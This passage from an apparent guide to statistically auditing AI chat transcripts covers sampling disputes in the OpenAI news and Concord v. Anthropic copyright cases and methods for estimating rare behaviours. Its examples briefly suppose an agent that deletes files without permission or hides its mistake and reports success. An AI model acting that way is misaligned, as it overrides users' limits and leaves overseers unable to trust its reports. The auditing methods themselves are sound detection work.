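The publishers told the court that OpenAI's June sampling plan would not produce statistically reliable results (Whitford, 2025, *OpenAI chat sampling plan not statistically reliable, news outlets tell US court*). In August the two sides agreed on a version of the plan under which the publishers would receive keyword counts that did not identify any particular chat or user (Whitford, 2025, *OpenAI, news outlets get green light to proceed with chat sampling plan*). The agreed terms may have differed from the June proposal in other ways.

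The test's result is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it found a difference. *OpenAI, news outlets at loggerheads over ChatGPT sampling in US copyright case* (Whitford, 2025) described the September filings as largely redacted and the parties as still in dispute. The publishers' 2026 motion refers to the findings, but they are blacked out in the public copy. In October 2025 the parties ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve deleted chats, with exceptions. Under the agreement they filed, *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), OpenAI continues to keep the logs of accounts linked to web domains that the publishers had named.

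### Search hits or the whole sample

In October 2025, while the 20 million conversations were being prepared, the parties disagreed about how many of them the publishers would see. OpenAI offered to run search terms and produce the matching chats, but the publishers wanted all 20 million. OpenAI (2025) argued in a letter to the court that the publishers had conceded, through their estimate of 0.001% to 0.006%, that at least 99.99% of the chats were irrelevant.

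Measuring how often a behavior occurs also requires the chats that don't show it, because they are part of the denominator. Suppose a search returns 1,000 chats, of which 100 contain copied text. The resulting 10% mainly reflects how well the search terms work. The 100 cases are 0.0005% of all 20 million chats. If users asked about the news in 400,000 chats, including these 100, the rate among those is 0.025%, which is 50 times as high. Both sides knew the total of 20 million, but the publishers couldn't have counted the chats about news, or those in which ChatGPT searched the web, from the hits alone. In their October 30 filing, quoted in *OpenAI slams court order*, they said they wanted the full sample to study how real users interact with ChatGPT, how it delivers news from the web and how often it hallucinates.

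The hits also provide no information about the relevant chats that the search missed. A search for publishers' names won't find a copied paragraph in a chat that never mentions the newspaper. An auditor would normally look for missed chats by reading a random sample of those that didn't match. But if the search missed 1,000 relevant chats among 20 million, a random sample of 10,000 would contain an average of 0.5 relevant chats. To find behavior this rare, the publishers needed a way to run other searches over the full text, for example by comparing every answer with their archives.

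OpenAI's privacy argument was nevertheless serious. People use ChatGPT to write to their partners, ask about their immigration status and manage their money. The users in the sample were not parties to the case, and the story someone tells can identify them even after names are removed. OpenAI cited *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, in which a lower court had ordered the disclosure of wiretapped calls without limiting the order to relevant ones, and an appeals court gave weight to the privacy of the people on the calls. OpenAI also noted that the publishers had called it disproportionate to produce 82,150 logs that one of the parties had generated. The News Plaintiffs (2025) replied in a letter that the privacy concern was a pretext.

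Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample on November 10. She thought users were adequately protected by the removal of identifying details and by a protective order, which restricts how the parties may use evidence. She later refused to reconsider. Judge Stein upheld her order on January 5, 2026, as Berg (2026) reported in *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case*. According to the publishers' sanctions motion, he found the privacy interest weaker than in the wiretap case because users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI. He added that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

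Producing fewer logs could have served most of the statistical purposes. OpenAI could have counted the chats by month, model and use of web search, run the publishers' own matching software over the full sample, and released the matches along with a small random sample of everything else. That would have exposed thousands of private conversations instead of millions. But OpenAI would have had to run the publishers' software on the right data, and by then the publishers didn't trust it to do so.

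### Replaced chats and redacted text

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for how it had handled the evidence. In their motion, they make several allegations about the 20 million chats. The public version is partly redacted, and OpenAI disputes their account.

The publishers allege that OpenAI let over a million conversations on their list be deleted before extracting them, even though the preservation order was in force for part of that time, and replaced them with others. OpenAI also replaced 731,402 conversations because of what it called a processing error. The motion describes each group as 5% of the sample and the two together as over two million chats. But 731,402 is only 3.7% of 20 million, so the total reaches two million only if nearly 1.3 million were deleted.

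Replacement restores the size of the sample but not its composition, because the substitutes come from the chats that survived. How much this matters depends on how unusual the lost chats were. Suppose 0.003% of ordinary chats are relevant, and that exactly one million chats on the original list were deleted and replaced:

| Relevance of the deleted chats | Relevant chats on the original list | After replacement | Understatement |
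|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the others | 600 | 600 | None |
| Twice as likely | 630 | 600 | 5% |
| Ten times as likely | 870 | 600 | 31% |

A moderate difference would hardly affect the overall rate. Only something like Judge Wang's hypothetical, in which users deleted specifically the chats that infringed copyright, would distort it badly.

The processing error may have done more damage to the sample of chats in which ChatGPT looked up web pages and used them in its answer, which the filings call retrieval-augmented generation, than to the rest. The publishers have separate claims about this practice, and they allege that the substitutions left too few such chats in the sample. The actual numbers are blacked out, but suppose that a million of the 20 million chats used web retrieval, that the error hit 600,000 of these, and that OpenAI replaced them with ordinary chats. The sample would lose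 60% of its retrieval chats, although the error affected less than 4% of all chats.

An auditor who has to accept replacements can limit the harm by asking for the identifiers of the lost chats, the reason for each loss and the rule for choosing substitutes. The auditor can then remove the substitutes and report the lost chats as missing. The publishers had picked the original chats, but they say OpenAI chose the replacements on its own.

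The logs OpenAI delivered in December 2025 contained over 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool. Judge Wang said this came to over a thousand per log across 15.4 million logs, and called the data "unusable". In January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence, OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions. The publishers say it still hides some of their names and web domains.

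Redaction can hide behavior in the chats without changing which chats are in the sample. The total stays at 20 million while the number of matches falls, so the calculated rate is too low. News articles are especially affected because they contain many names. Masking a one-word name in the middle of a copied 29-word passage leaves two runs of 14 words, which a program that looks for longer matches will miss. The court had relied on de-identification to justify producing the logs, so it could not simply do without redaction. OpenAI could have measured how many matches were lost by running the same searches on a random subset of the logs before and after redaction.

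The publishers ask the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample for any purpose. They want to keep using it themselves, "not as a representative dataset" but to show how OpenAI's products work. A sample doesn't have to be representative to prove that a behavior occurred. The publishers also want the court to find that the logs contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation. The surviving chats could not show that the missing ones contained it, so such a finding would rest on OpenAI's conduct.

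OpenAI filed its opposition in August. It accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It also argued that the publishers had mischaracterized events and based their request on practices that are routine in heavily litigated cases, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). OpenAI's own timeline of the lawsuit, which runs to October 30, 2026, mentions no ruling on the motion, but this is weak evidence that there was no ruling because the timeline doesn't mention the motion either.

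### A further 88 million logs

Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it had a filter to block the regurgitation of books and news articles. The number matches the combined size of two collections described in the publishers' motion, 78 million conversations from Project Giraffe and another 10 million. OpenAI had resisted producing such data, calling it incomplete and unrepresentative.

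OpenAI compiled these collections for its own evaluations, so their larger size doesn't make them representative. The publishers say neither collection contains web-retrieval data. The collections are useful for studying ChatGPT before the filter, when copying may have been more common. If an analyst pooled them with the 20 million logs, they would make up 81% of the total and largely determine the result. If the analyst instead compared them with the 20 million, less copying in the 20 million could come from the filter, from newer models or from how OpenAI selected the older chats.

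### What the sample could support

OpenAI relied on the 20 million chats in September 2026, when it asked the court to decide the case without a trial. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) reported that the company's expert had found 24 instances of verbatim regurgitation, a rate of 0.00012%. It gave the publishers' experts' rates as between 0.000002% and 0.00011%. The lowest of these must come from a larger set of chats, because a single instance in 20 million would be 0.000005%.

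The earlier estimate of 200 to 1,200 relevant chats covered any chat with potentially relevant content, while the expert counted only verbatim copies, so the 24 instances don't refute it. If the rate of 24 per 20 million held for all retained chats, every ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 instances.

Both sides also ran their own prompts through the models. OpenAI's expert found no regurgitation in over 68,000 outputs about 710 randomly selected works. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts and, by OpenAI's account, extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works. These experiments test what the models can reproduce under particular prompts, so they can't replace the logs as evidence of what users received.

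The disputes over the sample affect the figure of 24 in 20 million in different ways:

| Episode | Consequence for the figure |
|---|---|
| Reduction from 1.4 billion to 20 million | No bias if the draw was random, but less precision. Chance alone gives a 95% range of about 15 to 36 instances. At the same rate, the larger sample would have held about 1,680, give or take 5%. |
| Deleted, temporary, enterprise and API chats outside the frame | The rate describes retained consumer chats only. |
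| Secret result of the deletion test | Outsiders have no evidence for extending the rate to deleted chats. |
| Production of the whole sample | The publishers could run their own searches and look for instances that OpenAI's expert had missed. |
| Replacement of deleted chats | The rate is probably a little too low, or much too low if users deleted mainly the chats with copied text. |
| Replacement after the processing error | The overall rate may hardly change, but a separate rate for web-retrieval chats would be unreliable. |
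| Redaction | The count is too low if the expert searched the redacted text. The size of the error is unknown. |
| Order for 88 million more logs | These can show copying before the filter, but they can't repair the original sample. |

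## How many transcripts to read when the draw is random

OpenAI took the size of its two test samples, 5 million rows each, from *Concord v. Anthropic*, a copyright case in which the two sides had argued in detail about how large a random sample needs to be. The sample-size calculation works whenever the auditor has a complete list of the target population and a computer draws from it at random. It isn't guaranteed to work for samples obtained in other ways, so auditors need to judge the results from those samples against what a random draw of the same size would have produced.

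### The sample-size formula

Suppose a share *p* of all transcripts shows the behavior, and the auditor draws *n* transcripts at random. The share in the sample will typically differ from *p* by about one standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). In 95% of draws, it will fall within 1.96 standard errors of *p*.

Opinion polls quote this margin in percentage points, but a margin of three points is useless for a behavior that occurs in 0.006% of conversations. For rare behavior the auditor should set the margin relative to the prevalence. If the margin is to be a fraction *e* of *p*, then

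*e* × *p* = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 3.84 × (1 − *p*) / (*p* × *e*²).

| Relative margin | Cases the sample should contain | *n* if *p* is 1% | *n* if *p* is 0.1% | *n* if *p* is 0.006% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 1,500 | 15,400 | 256,000 |
| 25% | 61 | 6,100 | 61,400 | 1.02 million |
| 10% | 384 | 38,000 | 384,000 | 6.4 million |
| 5% | 1,537 | 152,000 | 1.54 million | 25.6 million |

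The precision of the estimated rate depends almost entirely on how many bad transcripts the sample contains. With 61 bad transcripts, the margin of error is about 25% of the estimated rate, whether the auditor read 6,000 transcripts to find them or a million. Halving that margin takes four times as many bad transcripts.

The auditor has to guess the prevalence, *p*, before drawing. A bad guess changes the margin but doesn't bias the estimate. A sample of 5 million contains 300 cases if the prevalence is 0.006%, for a margin of 11%. If the prevalence is 0.001%, the same sample contains 50 cases and the margin is 28%. A small pilot sample helps with the guess. Alternatively, the auditor can keep drawing until they have found a preset number of cases, *x*, and then estimate the prevalence as (*x* − 1)/(*n* − 1). Stopping when the rate looks right would bias the result.

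The size of the population is missing from the formula because it hardly matters. Each random draw has the same chance of hitting a bad transcript whether the list holds a hundred million entries or a billion. Size matters only when the sample uses up a noticeable part of the list, and then it helps. For a population of *N*, the auditor can reduce the sample to *n* / (1 + *n*/*N*). With a prevalence of 0.006% and a margin of 25%, this gives:

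| Transcripts in the population | Transcripts to draw |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 929,000 |
| 100 million | 1,014,000 |
| 1 billion | 1,023,000 |
| Unlimited | 1,024,000 |

### Concord v. Anthropic

Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic on October 18, 2023, alleging that it had trained Claude on their song lyrics and that Claude reproduced them for users. They wanted Claude's lyric-related records from September 22, 2023 to March 22, 2024. Searching all of these records for more than the 500 songs in the suit was too burdensome. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen therefore required Anthropic to produce a "statistically significant" sample and barred it from arguing later that the sample did not represent the six months (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Resolving Discovery Disputes*, 2025).

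Chen (2025), a data scientist at Anthropic, pointed out in *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal* that statistical significance is a property of test results. She took the judge to be asking for a sample large enough to estimate how often users asked for lyrics, and she proposed sampling 1 million records out of "hundreds of millions". She used the formula above with a prevalence of 0.006% and a margin of 25%, which gives 1,024,365.

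The publishers accepted the 0.006% for the sake of the calculation but wanted a margin of 5%. Their expert, Buchan, arrived at 24.5 million records, while the formula gives 25.6 million. Buchan may have corrected for population size, since a population of about 570 million would account for the difference.

Both sides defended their margins of error in Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025). The publishers called 5% common practice and put 25% at the "very outer threshold". They also objected to assuming a single prevalence, because the case turned on several kinds of prompts, some much rarer than others. Their example was an Anthropic founder using Claude to look for the publishers' lyrics. Anthropic replied that the publishers had always described lyric requests as a massive phenomenon and were now treating them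 as very rare. It argued that a million records would be plenty if the requests were common. Chen added that statisticians regard an unnecessarily large sample as an unethical waste of resources.

Anthropic's reply works for lyric requests as a whole but not for the rarer kinds. Suppose one lyric request in 50 is of a kind that matters especially to the case:

| Records | Expected lyric requests | Expected requests of the rare kind |
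|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 60 | 1 |
| 5 million | 300 | 6 |
| 24.5 million | 1,470 | 29 |

Only the largest sample would be much use for estimating how common the rare kind of transcript is. A random sample is the wrong way to look for a founder's prompts. Anthropic could search for them by account, and one authentic record would be enough to prove that they exist.

Anthropic also expected the publishers to object that a million records was too small a fraction of the total. It cited cases in which courts had accepted 5% of a population of 43,000 and 15% of a population of 13,000, to show that the fraction may shrink as the population grows. Those two samples were nearly the same size, 2,150 and 1,950.

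The right margin depends on what the estimate is for, and no statistical rule determines it. At the hearing, Buchan accepted margins from 5% to 25% and Chen accepted 10% to 50%, so their ranges overlapped from 10% to 25%. Van Keulen chose "approximately 11.3%" in the *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). That is the margin for exactly 5 million records, so she probably picked that round number first.

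The judge also struck out Chen's paragraph defending the 25% margin, because it cited an article that did not exist. In *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), Dukanovic states that Anthropic's lawyers had found a real article and asked Claude to format the citation, and Claude gave the wrong title and authors. The real article, by Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke, recommends relative margins of 10% to 50% for rare events. Larger margins make the intervals unreliable, and smaller ones often require impractically large samples. Both Chen's 25% and the judge's 11.3% are within that range.

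### How the court's sample was drawn

The publishers proposed taking records from a fixed set of days before and after the lawsuit. Chen objected that weekdays differ from weekends, that Claude's user base was changing quickly, and that the days around the filing might include many of the publishers' own tests. These are good objections, and taking more records from the same days would not resolve them. Chen was less careful in claiming that a million records would "neutralize" differences between users and times of day. Random selection balances those differences on average at any sample size, and a larger sample only makes the remaining chance differences smaller.

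In their joint filing, Concord Music Group and Anthropic disagreed about what counts as a random sample. Anthropic's lawyers defined it as one in which every record has the same chance of selection. The court's design doesn't meet that definition. Judge van Keulen ordered 2.5 million random records from the 27 days up to the filing of the suit and 2.5 million from the 156 days after it. If traffic was level, a record from the earlier period was 5.8 times as likely to be selected as one from the later period. If traffic was growing, the ratio was higher.

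Weights can correct for this, but simply pooling the 5 million records gives a wrong rate for the six months. Suppose lyric requests make up 0.012% of the earlier records and 0.006% of the later ones. The pooled rate is 0.009%, while the true rate, again with level traffic, is 0.0069%. If prevalence is 0.006% throughout, the weighted estimate for the whole period has a margin of about 14% instead of 11.3%.

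In return, the equal halves make it easier to compare Claude before and after the lawsuit. But each half would contain only about 150 lyric requests, so the rate would have to change by roughly a third for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

A random draw also picks up records that don't belong in the target population. Before the publishers sued, their investigators tested Claude, and their prompts went into the same database as everyone else's. By May 2025 the publishers had handed over 4,659 prompts and outputs from this investigation. At a prevalence of 0.006%, 500 million records would contain 30,000 lyric requests. If all 4,659 fell within the six months and asked for lyrics, the publishers would have made about 16% of those requests.

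In October 2025 van Keulen ordered the publishers to disclose how many of their own prompts were in the random sample, how many of those had produced lyrics and how many had failed. The parties disagreed over whether this also applied to some 15,000 other records, which Anthropic had found by searching for titles and lyrics of the songs in the suit (Concord Music Group and Anthropic, *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order*, 2025). The publishers said these records were not a sample "in any sense", and that figures from them could mislead. They were right that the records can't show how often Claude's safeguards fail in general, but a reader of search results still needs to know which ones came from a party's own tests. Van Keulen ordered the disclosure for these records too, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees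 with Anthropic that it should be allowed* (2025).

A later order used random selection to determine which records Anthropic must preserve. Mealey's *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says* (2026) reported in July 2026 that the company must keep 250 million randomly selected records from before January 28 and another 250 million from between that date and March 24, along with any records from the period that contain certain relevant terms. The publishers filed a second lawsuit on January 28, according to Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers File Fresh Anthropic AI Suit With Piracy Claim* (2026), so the order again appears to divide the data into records from before and after the filing.

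A random sample of 500 million records is larger than necessary to estimate the rate of lyric requests. At a rate of 0.006%, it would contain about 30,000 of them, giving a margin of error of about 1% of the estimated rate. But a random subset of a random sample is still random, so the parties can use the larger sample to choose a size later, or draw again for a rarer behavior, without depending on which records remain under Anthropic's ordinary deletion schedule.

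### Samples with few cases or none

An auditor who reads *n* random transcripts and finds no case of the behavior can still put an upper limit on its prevalence. If the true prevalence is *p*, the chance of drawing *n* clean transcripts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. This limit is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and statisticians call this the rule of three.

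So 300 clean transcripts put an upper limit of about 1% on the prevalence, and 3,000 put it at about 0.1%. If the agent runs a million times a month, 3,000 clean transcripts are still compatible with 1,000 bad runs. The rule also assumes that the auditor recognizes every case. An auditor who overlooks one case in five has to divide the limit by 0.8, which raises the second limit to 0.125%.

The usual margin of error is unreliable when a sample contains only a few cases. For two bad transcripts, it gives a range of about −0.8 to 4.8, but a count can't be negative. The exact method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives the range of true rates compatible with the count. If the true rate were at the lower limit, a count at least this high would occur in only 2.5% of samples, and if it were at the upper limit, a count at least this low would occur in only 2.5%. For rare behavior, the limits in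 the table hold for any large sample, and the auditor divides them by *n* to get limits on the prevalence.

| Cases found | Exact 95% interval | Usual formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 to 0 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | −1.0 to 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 | −0.8 to 4.8 |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 | 0.6 to 9.4 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 3.8 to 16.2 |
| 50 | 37 to 66 | 36 to 64 |

Two bad runs in 1,000 therefore give an interval of about 0.02% to 0.72% for the prevalence. The upper limit for zero cases is 3.7 here rather than 3 because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. An auditor who reports only an upper limit can use 3. The two methods nearly agree by 50 cases.

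### Many transcripts from one user or task

These calculations all assume the auditor drew each transcript separately. It is often easier to draw users or tasks and read all of their transcripts. Transcripts from one user tend to resemble each other, so the fiftieth adds less information than the first.

The design effect measures the loss. If the auditor reads *m* transcripts from each user, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

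1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *ρ* (rho) measures how alike one user's transcripts are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than transcripts from different users, and 1 if each user's transcripts are either all bad or all fine. Dividing the number of transcripts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

Suppose an auditor draws 100 users, reads 50 transcripts from each and finds the behavior in 2% of them. With *ρ* at 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the 5,000 transcripts give about as much precision as 850 drawn independently. The margin of error is 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for 5,000 independent transcripts. With the same amount of reading, the auditor could have drawn one transcript from each of 5,000 users, but would again need weights because heavy users have more transcripts.

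Clustering is most dangerous when the auditor finds nothing. Suppose 5,000 transcripts from 100 users are all clean, but the behavior depends on how a user has configured the agent, so it appears in all of that user's runs or in none. The auditor has effectively checked only 100 configurations, so the rule of three puts the upper limit on the behavior's rate at 3%, rather than the 0.06% it would give for 5,000 independent transcripts.

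Days are also clusters, which is another reason to avoid the publishers' fixed days. Suppose the publishers had received 24.5 million records from 14 randomly chosen days, and the rate of lyric requests typically varied by 20% from day to day. The margin of error would be over 11%, about the same as for 5 million records drawn from the whole six months. Taking more records from those 14 days would barely have reduced it.

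A simple random draw of individual transcripts avoids this problem, even if some users appear more than once, as long as the conclusion concerns only the population on the list. The problem returns if the auditor uses October's transcripts to predict November's, when different users may be active. To check for it, the auditor needs to know which transcripts come from the same user. In the Claude case, the US District Court for the Northern District of California let Anthropic hide outside users' names only if it linked each user's prompts to a pseudonym, which would be enough for this check.

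### Sampling in proportion to a risk score

At a prevalence of 0.1%, a random sample of 10,000 transcripts contains about ten bad ones. An auditor who can't read more than that can use an automated risk score to draw suspicious transcripts more often. Weighting each transcript by the inverse of its inclusion probability then corrects the estimate for this oversampling.

Suppose a million transcripts include 1,000 bad ones. A classifier gives 20,000 transcripts a high score, including 800 of the bad ones. The auditor draws 5,000 of the high-scoring transcripts, or one in 4, and 5,000 of the rest, or one in 196. On average the sample contains 200 bad transcripts from the first group, each counting for 4, and about one from the second, counting for 196. The estimated total averages 800 + 200 = 1,000, the true number.

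If the classifier is useless, the high-scoring group contains only 20 bad transcripts and the rest contain 980. The auditor then finds about five in each group, and the estimate averages 20 + 980 = 1,000 again. Only the precision suffers:

| Draw of 10,000 transcripts | Bad ones read, on average | Average estimate | Approximate margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 10 | 1,000 | 62% |
| Useful score, 5,000 from each group | 201 | 1,000 | 40% |
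| Useful score, 2,000 high and 8,000 low | 82 | 1,000 | 35% |
| Useless score, 5,000 from each group | 10 | 1,000 | 86% |

The third design beats the second although it finds fewer than half as many bad transcripts. Most of the uncertainty comes from the bad transcripts that the classifier missed, and in the second design, over a third of samples contain none of them. When that happens, the estimate is around 800 and the margin calculated from the sample is deceptively small.

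Pinterest's system, described earlier, works this way with a continuous score instead of two groups. For transcripts, a version of its formula would give each one the sampling weight

*w* = *s*^*γ* + *ε*,

where *s* is the risk score and the exponent *γ* (gamma) sets how strongly the draw favors high scores. The small constant that keeps every weight above zero is *ε* (epsilon). Pinterest also multiplies by the number of views. To draw from a stream too large to list, its software picks a random number *U* between 0 and 1 for each item, computes −log(*U*)/*w*, and keeps the items with the smallest results. The cutoff between kept and discarded items then gives each item's approximate inclusion probability, so the software has to store it.

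Dobi and colleagues tested how strongly to favor high scores on a simulated population of 300,000 items, about 0.5% of them violations, with 10,000 draws at a time:

| *γ* | Violations in the sample | Width of the 95% interval | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (score ignored) | 0.5% | 1.9 times as wide as at *γ* = 1 | Not given |
| 1 | 1.9% | 1 | 43% of the draws |
| 2 | Not given | About 15% narrower | 8% |
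| 4 | 20% | 2.9 times as wide | About 1% |

At the highest setting, a fifth of the sample consisted of violations, but the estimate was worse than if the software had ignored the score, because the few low-scoring violations in the sample had enormous weights and dominated the result. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest *γ* that yields enough violations. Pinterest uses a *γ* of 1 in production, which yields 6 to 11 times as many violations as a draw based on views alone, for the same amount of labeling.

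When the simulated score was made progressively worse at telling violations from other items, the interval widened by 27% and then by 63%, but the average error of the estimate never exceeded 0.3% of the true value. The effective sample size hardly changed, because it reflects how uneven the weights are, not how many violations the sample contains. An auditor should therefore report both the interval and the effective sample size. When Pinterest replaces its scoring model, it runs the old and new scores side by side and checks that the estimates agree within their margins of error.

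The method depends on every transcript having some chance of selection. If the auditor in the example had read only high-scoring transcripts, the estimate would have settled at 800, and the auditor would have missed the other 200 even after reading all 20,000 of them.

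## Estimating the error when the selection is unknown

Often nobody knows how the transcripts were selected, and then the margins of error for a random sample don't apply. An auditor can still work out how wrong the observed rate might be, but the answer depends on what they assume. As Manski (2003) notes in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, inference always requires assumptions about the population and the sampling process. The methods below start with almost no assumptions and give more precise answers as the assumptions get stronger.

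### Worst-case bounds

Suppose the auditor has a random sample from the covered part of the population and knows nothing about the rest. Let *c* be the coverage, *p* the rate of bad transcripts in the covered part and *q* the rate in the uncovered part. The overall rate is

*cp* + (1 − *c*)*q*.

The unknown *q* must be between 0 and 1, so the overall rate is between *cp* and *cp* + 1 − *c*.

With 95% coverage and a covered rate of 0.1%, the bounds are 0.095% and 5.1%. The upper bound is more than 50 times the lower one, even though 95% coverage would nearly satisfy the Office of Management and Budget. The gap between the bounds is always 1 − *c*, and reading more transcripts doesn't narrow it. A gap of five percentage points may be tolerable in a survey of car ownership, but not in an audit of something that happens once in a thousand runs. If two systems each have 95% coverage, the auditor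 can be sure which is worse only if their covered rates differ by more than 5.3 points.

If the auditor can't identify any part of the population that was sampled at random, the bounds have to allow for every unread transcript being either good or bad. Suppose the auditor reads the 500 runs that drew complaints, out of a million that month, and finds 10 bad ones. The month had at least 10 bad runs and at least 490 good ones, so the rate of bad runs is between 0.001% and 99.951%.

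*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applies these bounds, which Manski published in 1989, to election polls. In the summer of 2024, the *New York Times* and Siena College called more than 113,000 voters and got 1,532 responses, a response rate of 1.4%. Among respondents who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. Without any assumption about the people who didn't respond, the estimate becomes 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points.

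Dominitz and Manski then added assumptions one at a time. About two-thirds of registered voters identify with a party, and they split almost evenly, so perhaps between 30% and 70% of nonrespondents preferred Trump. Assuming that range reduces the margin to 19.7 points. If nonrespondents were instead between 0 and 10 points less favorable to Trump than respondents, the estimate is 49.5% with a margin of 5.1. Almost all of the gain in precision comes from the assumptions, since the 1,532 answers are the same throughout.

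An auditor can narrow the bounds for transcripts in the same way. If the auditor has good reason to think that uncovered runs go wrong at most ten times as often as covered ones, then *q* is at most 1% and the overall rate is between 0.095% and 0.145%. It may be easier to work backwards from a claim. Suppose the company says that fewer than 0.2% of all runs are bad. The claim fails if *q* exceeds (0.2% − 0.095%)/5%, or 2.1%, which is 21 times the covered rate. The auditor can then ask whether customers who switch off logging use the agent in ways that could plausibly make it go wrong that much more often.

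Dominitz and Manski recommend the midpoint of the bounds as the single best estimate because it minimizes the largest possible error. This makes sense for a close election but not for rare behavior. In the example above, the midpoint is 2.6%, or 26 times the rate in the covered runs, and almost all of it comes from runs the auditor knows nothing about. An auditor should report the two bounds instead.

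Sampling error widens the bounds a little. Imbens and Manski point out in *Confidence intervals for partially identified parameters* that the true value can't be near both ends of a wide range at once, so a one-sided margin at each end is enough. If the covered rate of 0.1% comes from 10 bad runs in a random sample of 10,000, the range widens from 0.095%–5.1% to about 0.05%–5.2%.

### Assuming how selective the route was

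Worst-case bounds allow for every missing transcript being bad, which is seldom believable. A sensitivity analysis instead assumes how strongly the selection favored bad transcripts. Let *k* be the average probability that a bad transcript was included in the sample, divided by the average probability for a good one. Selection multiplies the odds of bad to good by *k*, so the auditor divides the observed odds by *k* to estimate the true odds.

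If 2% of the sample is bad, the sample odds are 2 to 98, or 0.0204. If *k* is 5, the true odds are 0.0041 and the true rate is 0.4%. If *k* is 1/5, the true odds are 0.102 and the true rate is 9.3%.

| *k* | True rate if 2% of the sample is bad |
|---|---|
| 1/20 | 29% |
| 1/5 | 9.3% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.4% |
| 20 | 0.1% |
| 2,040 | 0.001% |

In the last row, the 10 bad runs among the complaints were the month's only bad runs. Transcripts that had no chance of inclusion count as zeros in the averages, so if half of the bad runs left no log, *k* is halved.

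Justifying a range for *k* is harder than the calculation itself. The best evidence is how the transcripts reached the auditor, because the ratios from successive stages multiply. Suppose customers report 10% of the runs in which the agent deletes a file without permission and 0.1% of all other runs, which gives a factor of 100. An engineer then removes unfinished runs, which make up 30% of the reported deletions and 5% of the other reports, for a factor of 0.70/0.95, or 0.74. Multiplying the two factors gives a *k* of 74, so an observed deletion rate of 2% implies a true rate of about 0.03%. If the auditor knows only that customers report between 5% and 30% of the deletions, *k* is between 37 and 221, and the true rate is between about 0.009% and 0.055%.

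Sometimes the auditor can defend a claim about the direction of the error but not its size. If the sample consists of customer complaints, for example, *k* should be above 1 for runs where the agent deleted files, so the observed rate overstates the true one. But if an agent hides its mistake and reports success, the customer has no reason to complain. Such runs may be less likely than average to reach the auditor, in which case the observed rate understates the true one.

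Past cases suggest how large *k* can be. In the *Literary Digest* poll, Landon's supporters were about 1.6 times as likely as Roosevelt's to return the ballot. Kawano and colleagues set *k* to 1.9 for rejected responses in their experiment with rated conversations because the resulting bias matches that of a typical online opt-in panel. Selection through general willingness to take part may therefore produce values of around 2. Selection that depends on the behavior itself can be far stronger. Software that stores every run ending in an error and 1% of the others has a *k* of 100 for errors. An auditor who assumes a *k* between 1/2 and 2 therefore needs evidence that selection did not depend on the behavior at any step before the transcripts reached the auditor.

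It also helps to report the value of *k* at which the conclusion would change. If the company claims a rate below 0.1% and the sample shows 2%, both figures can be right only if bad runs were more than 20 times as likely as good ones to reach the auditor. That is quite possible if the sample came from complaints, but if it came from a supposedly random export, it would mean that the export had gone badly wrong.

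The auditor should apply the range of *k* to both ends of the ordinary confidence interval, not just to the observed rate. For 10 bad runs in 500, that interval is roughly 1.1% to 3.6%. With *k* anywhere between 1/5 and 5, the full range is 0.2% to 16%. If the sample contains no bad runs, the estimated rate stays at zero for any *k* in this range, but the auditor can still adjust the upper limit. For 500 clean runs, that limit is 0.6%, and it rises to 2.9% if bad runs were a fifth as likely as other runs to be included.

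### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, expresses the error in terms of a correlation. Let *R* be 1 for every transcript in the sample and 0 for every other transcript in the population, and let *y* be 1 for bad transcripts and 0 for good ones. The rate in the sample minus the rate in the population equals the covariance of *R* and *y* divided by *f*, the fraction of the population in the sample. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Substituting this gives

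error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*,

where *ρ* (rho) is now the correlation between inclusion and behavior, and *σ* (sigma) is the standard deviation of the behavior, √(*p*(1 − *p*)) for a true rate of *p*. The identity is exact for any sample, however it arose, as long as the labels are correct.

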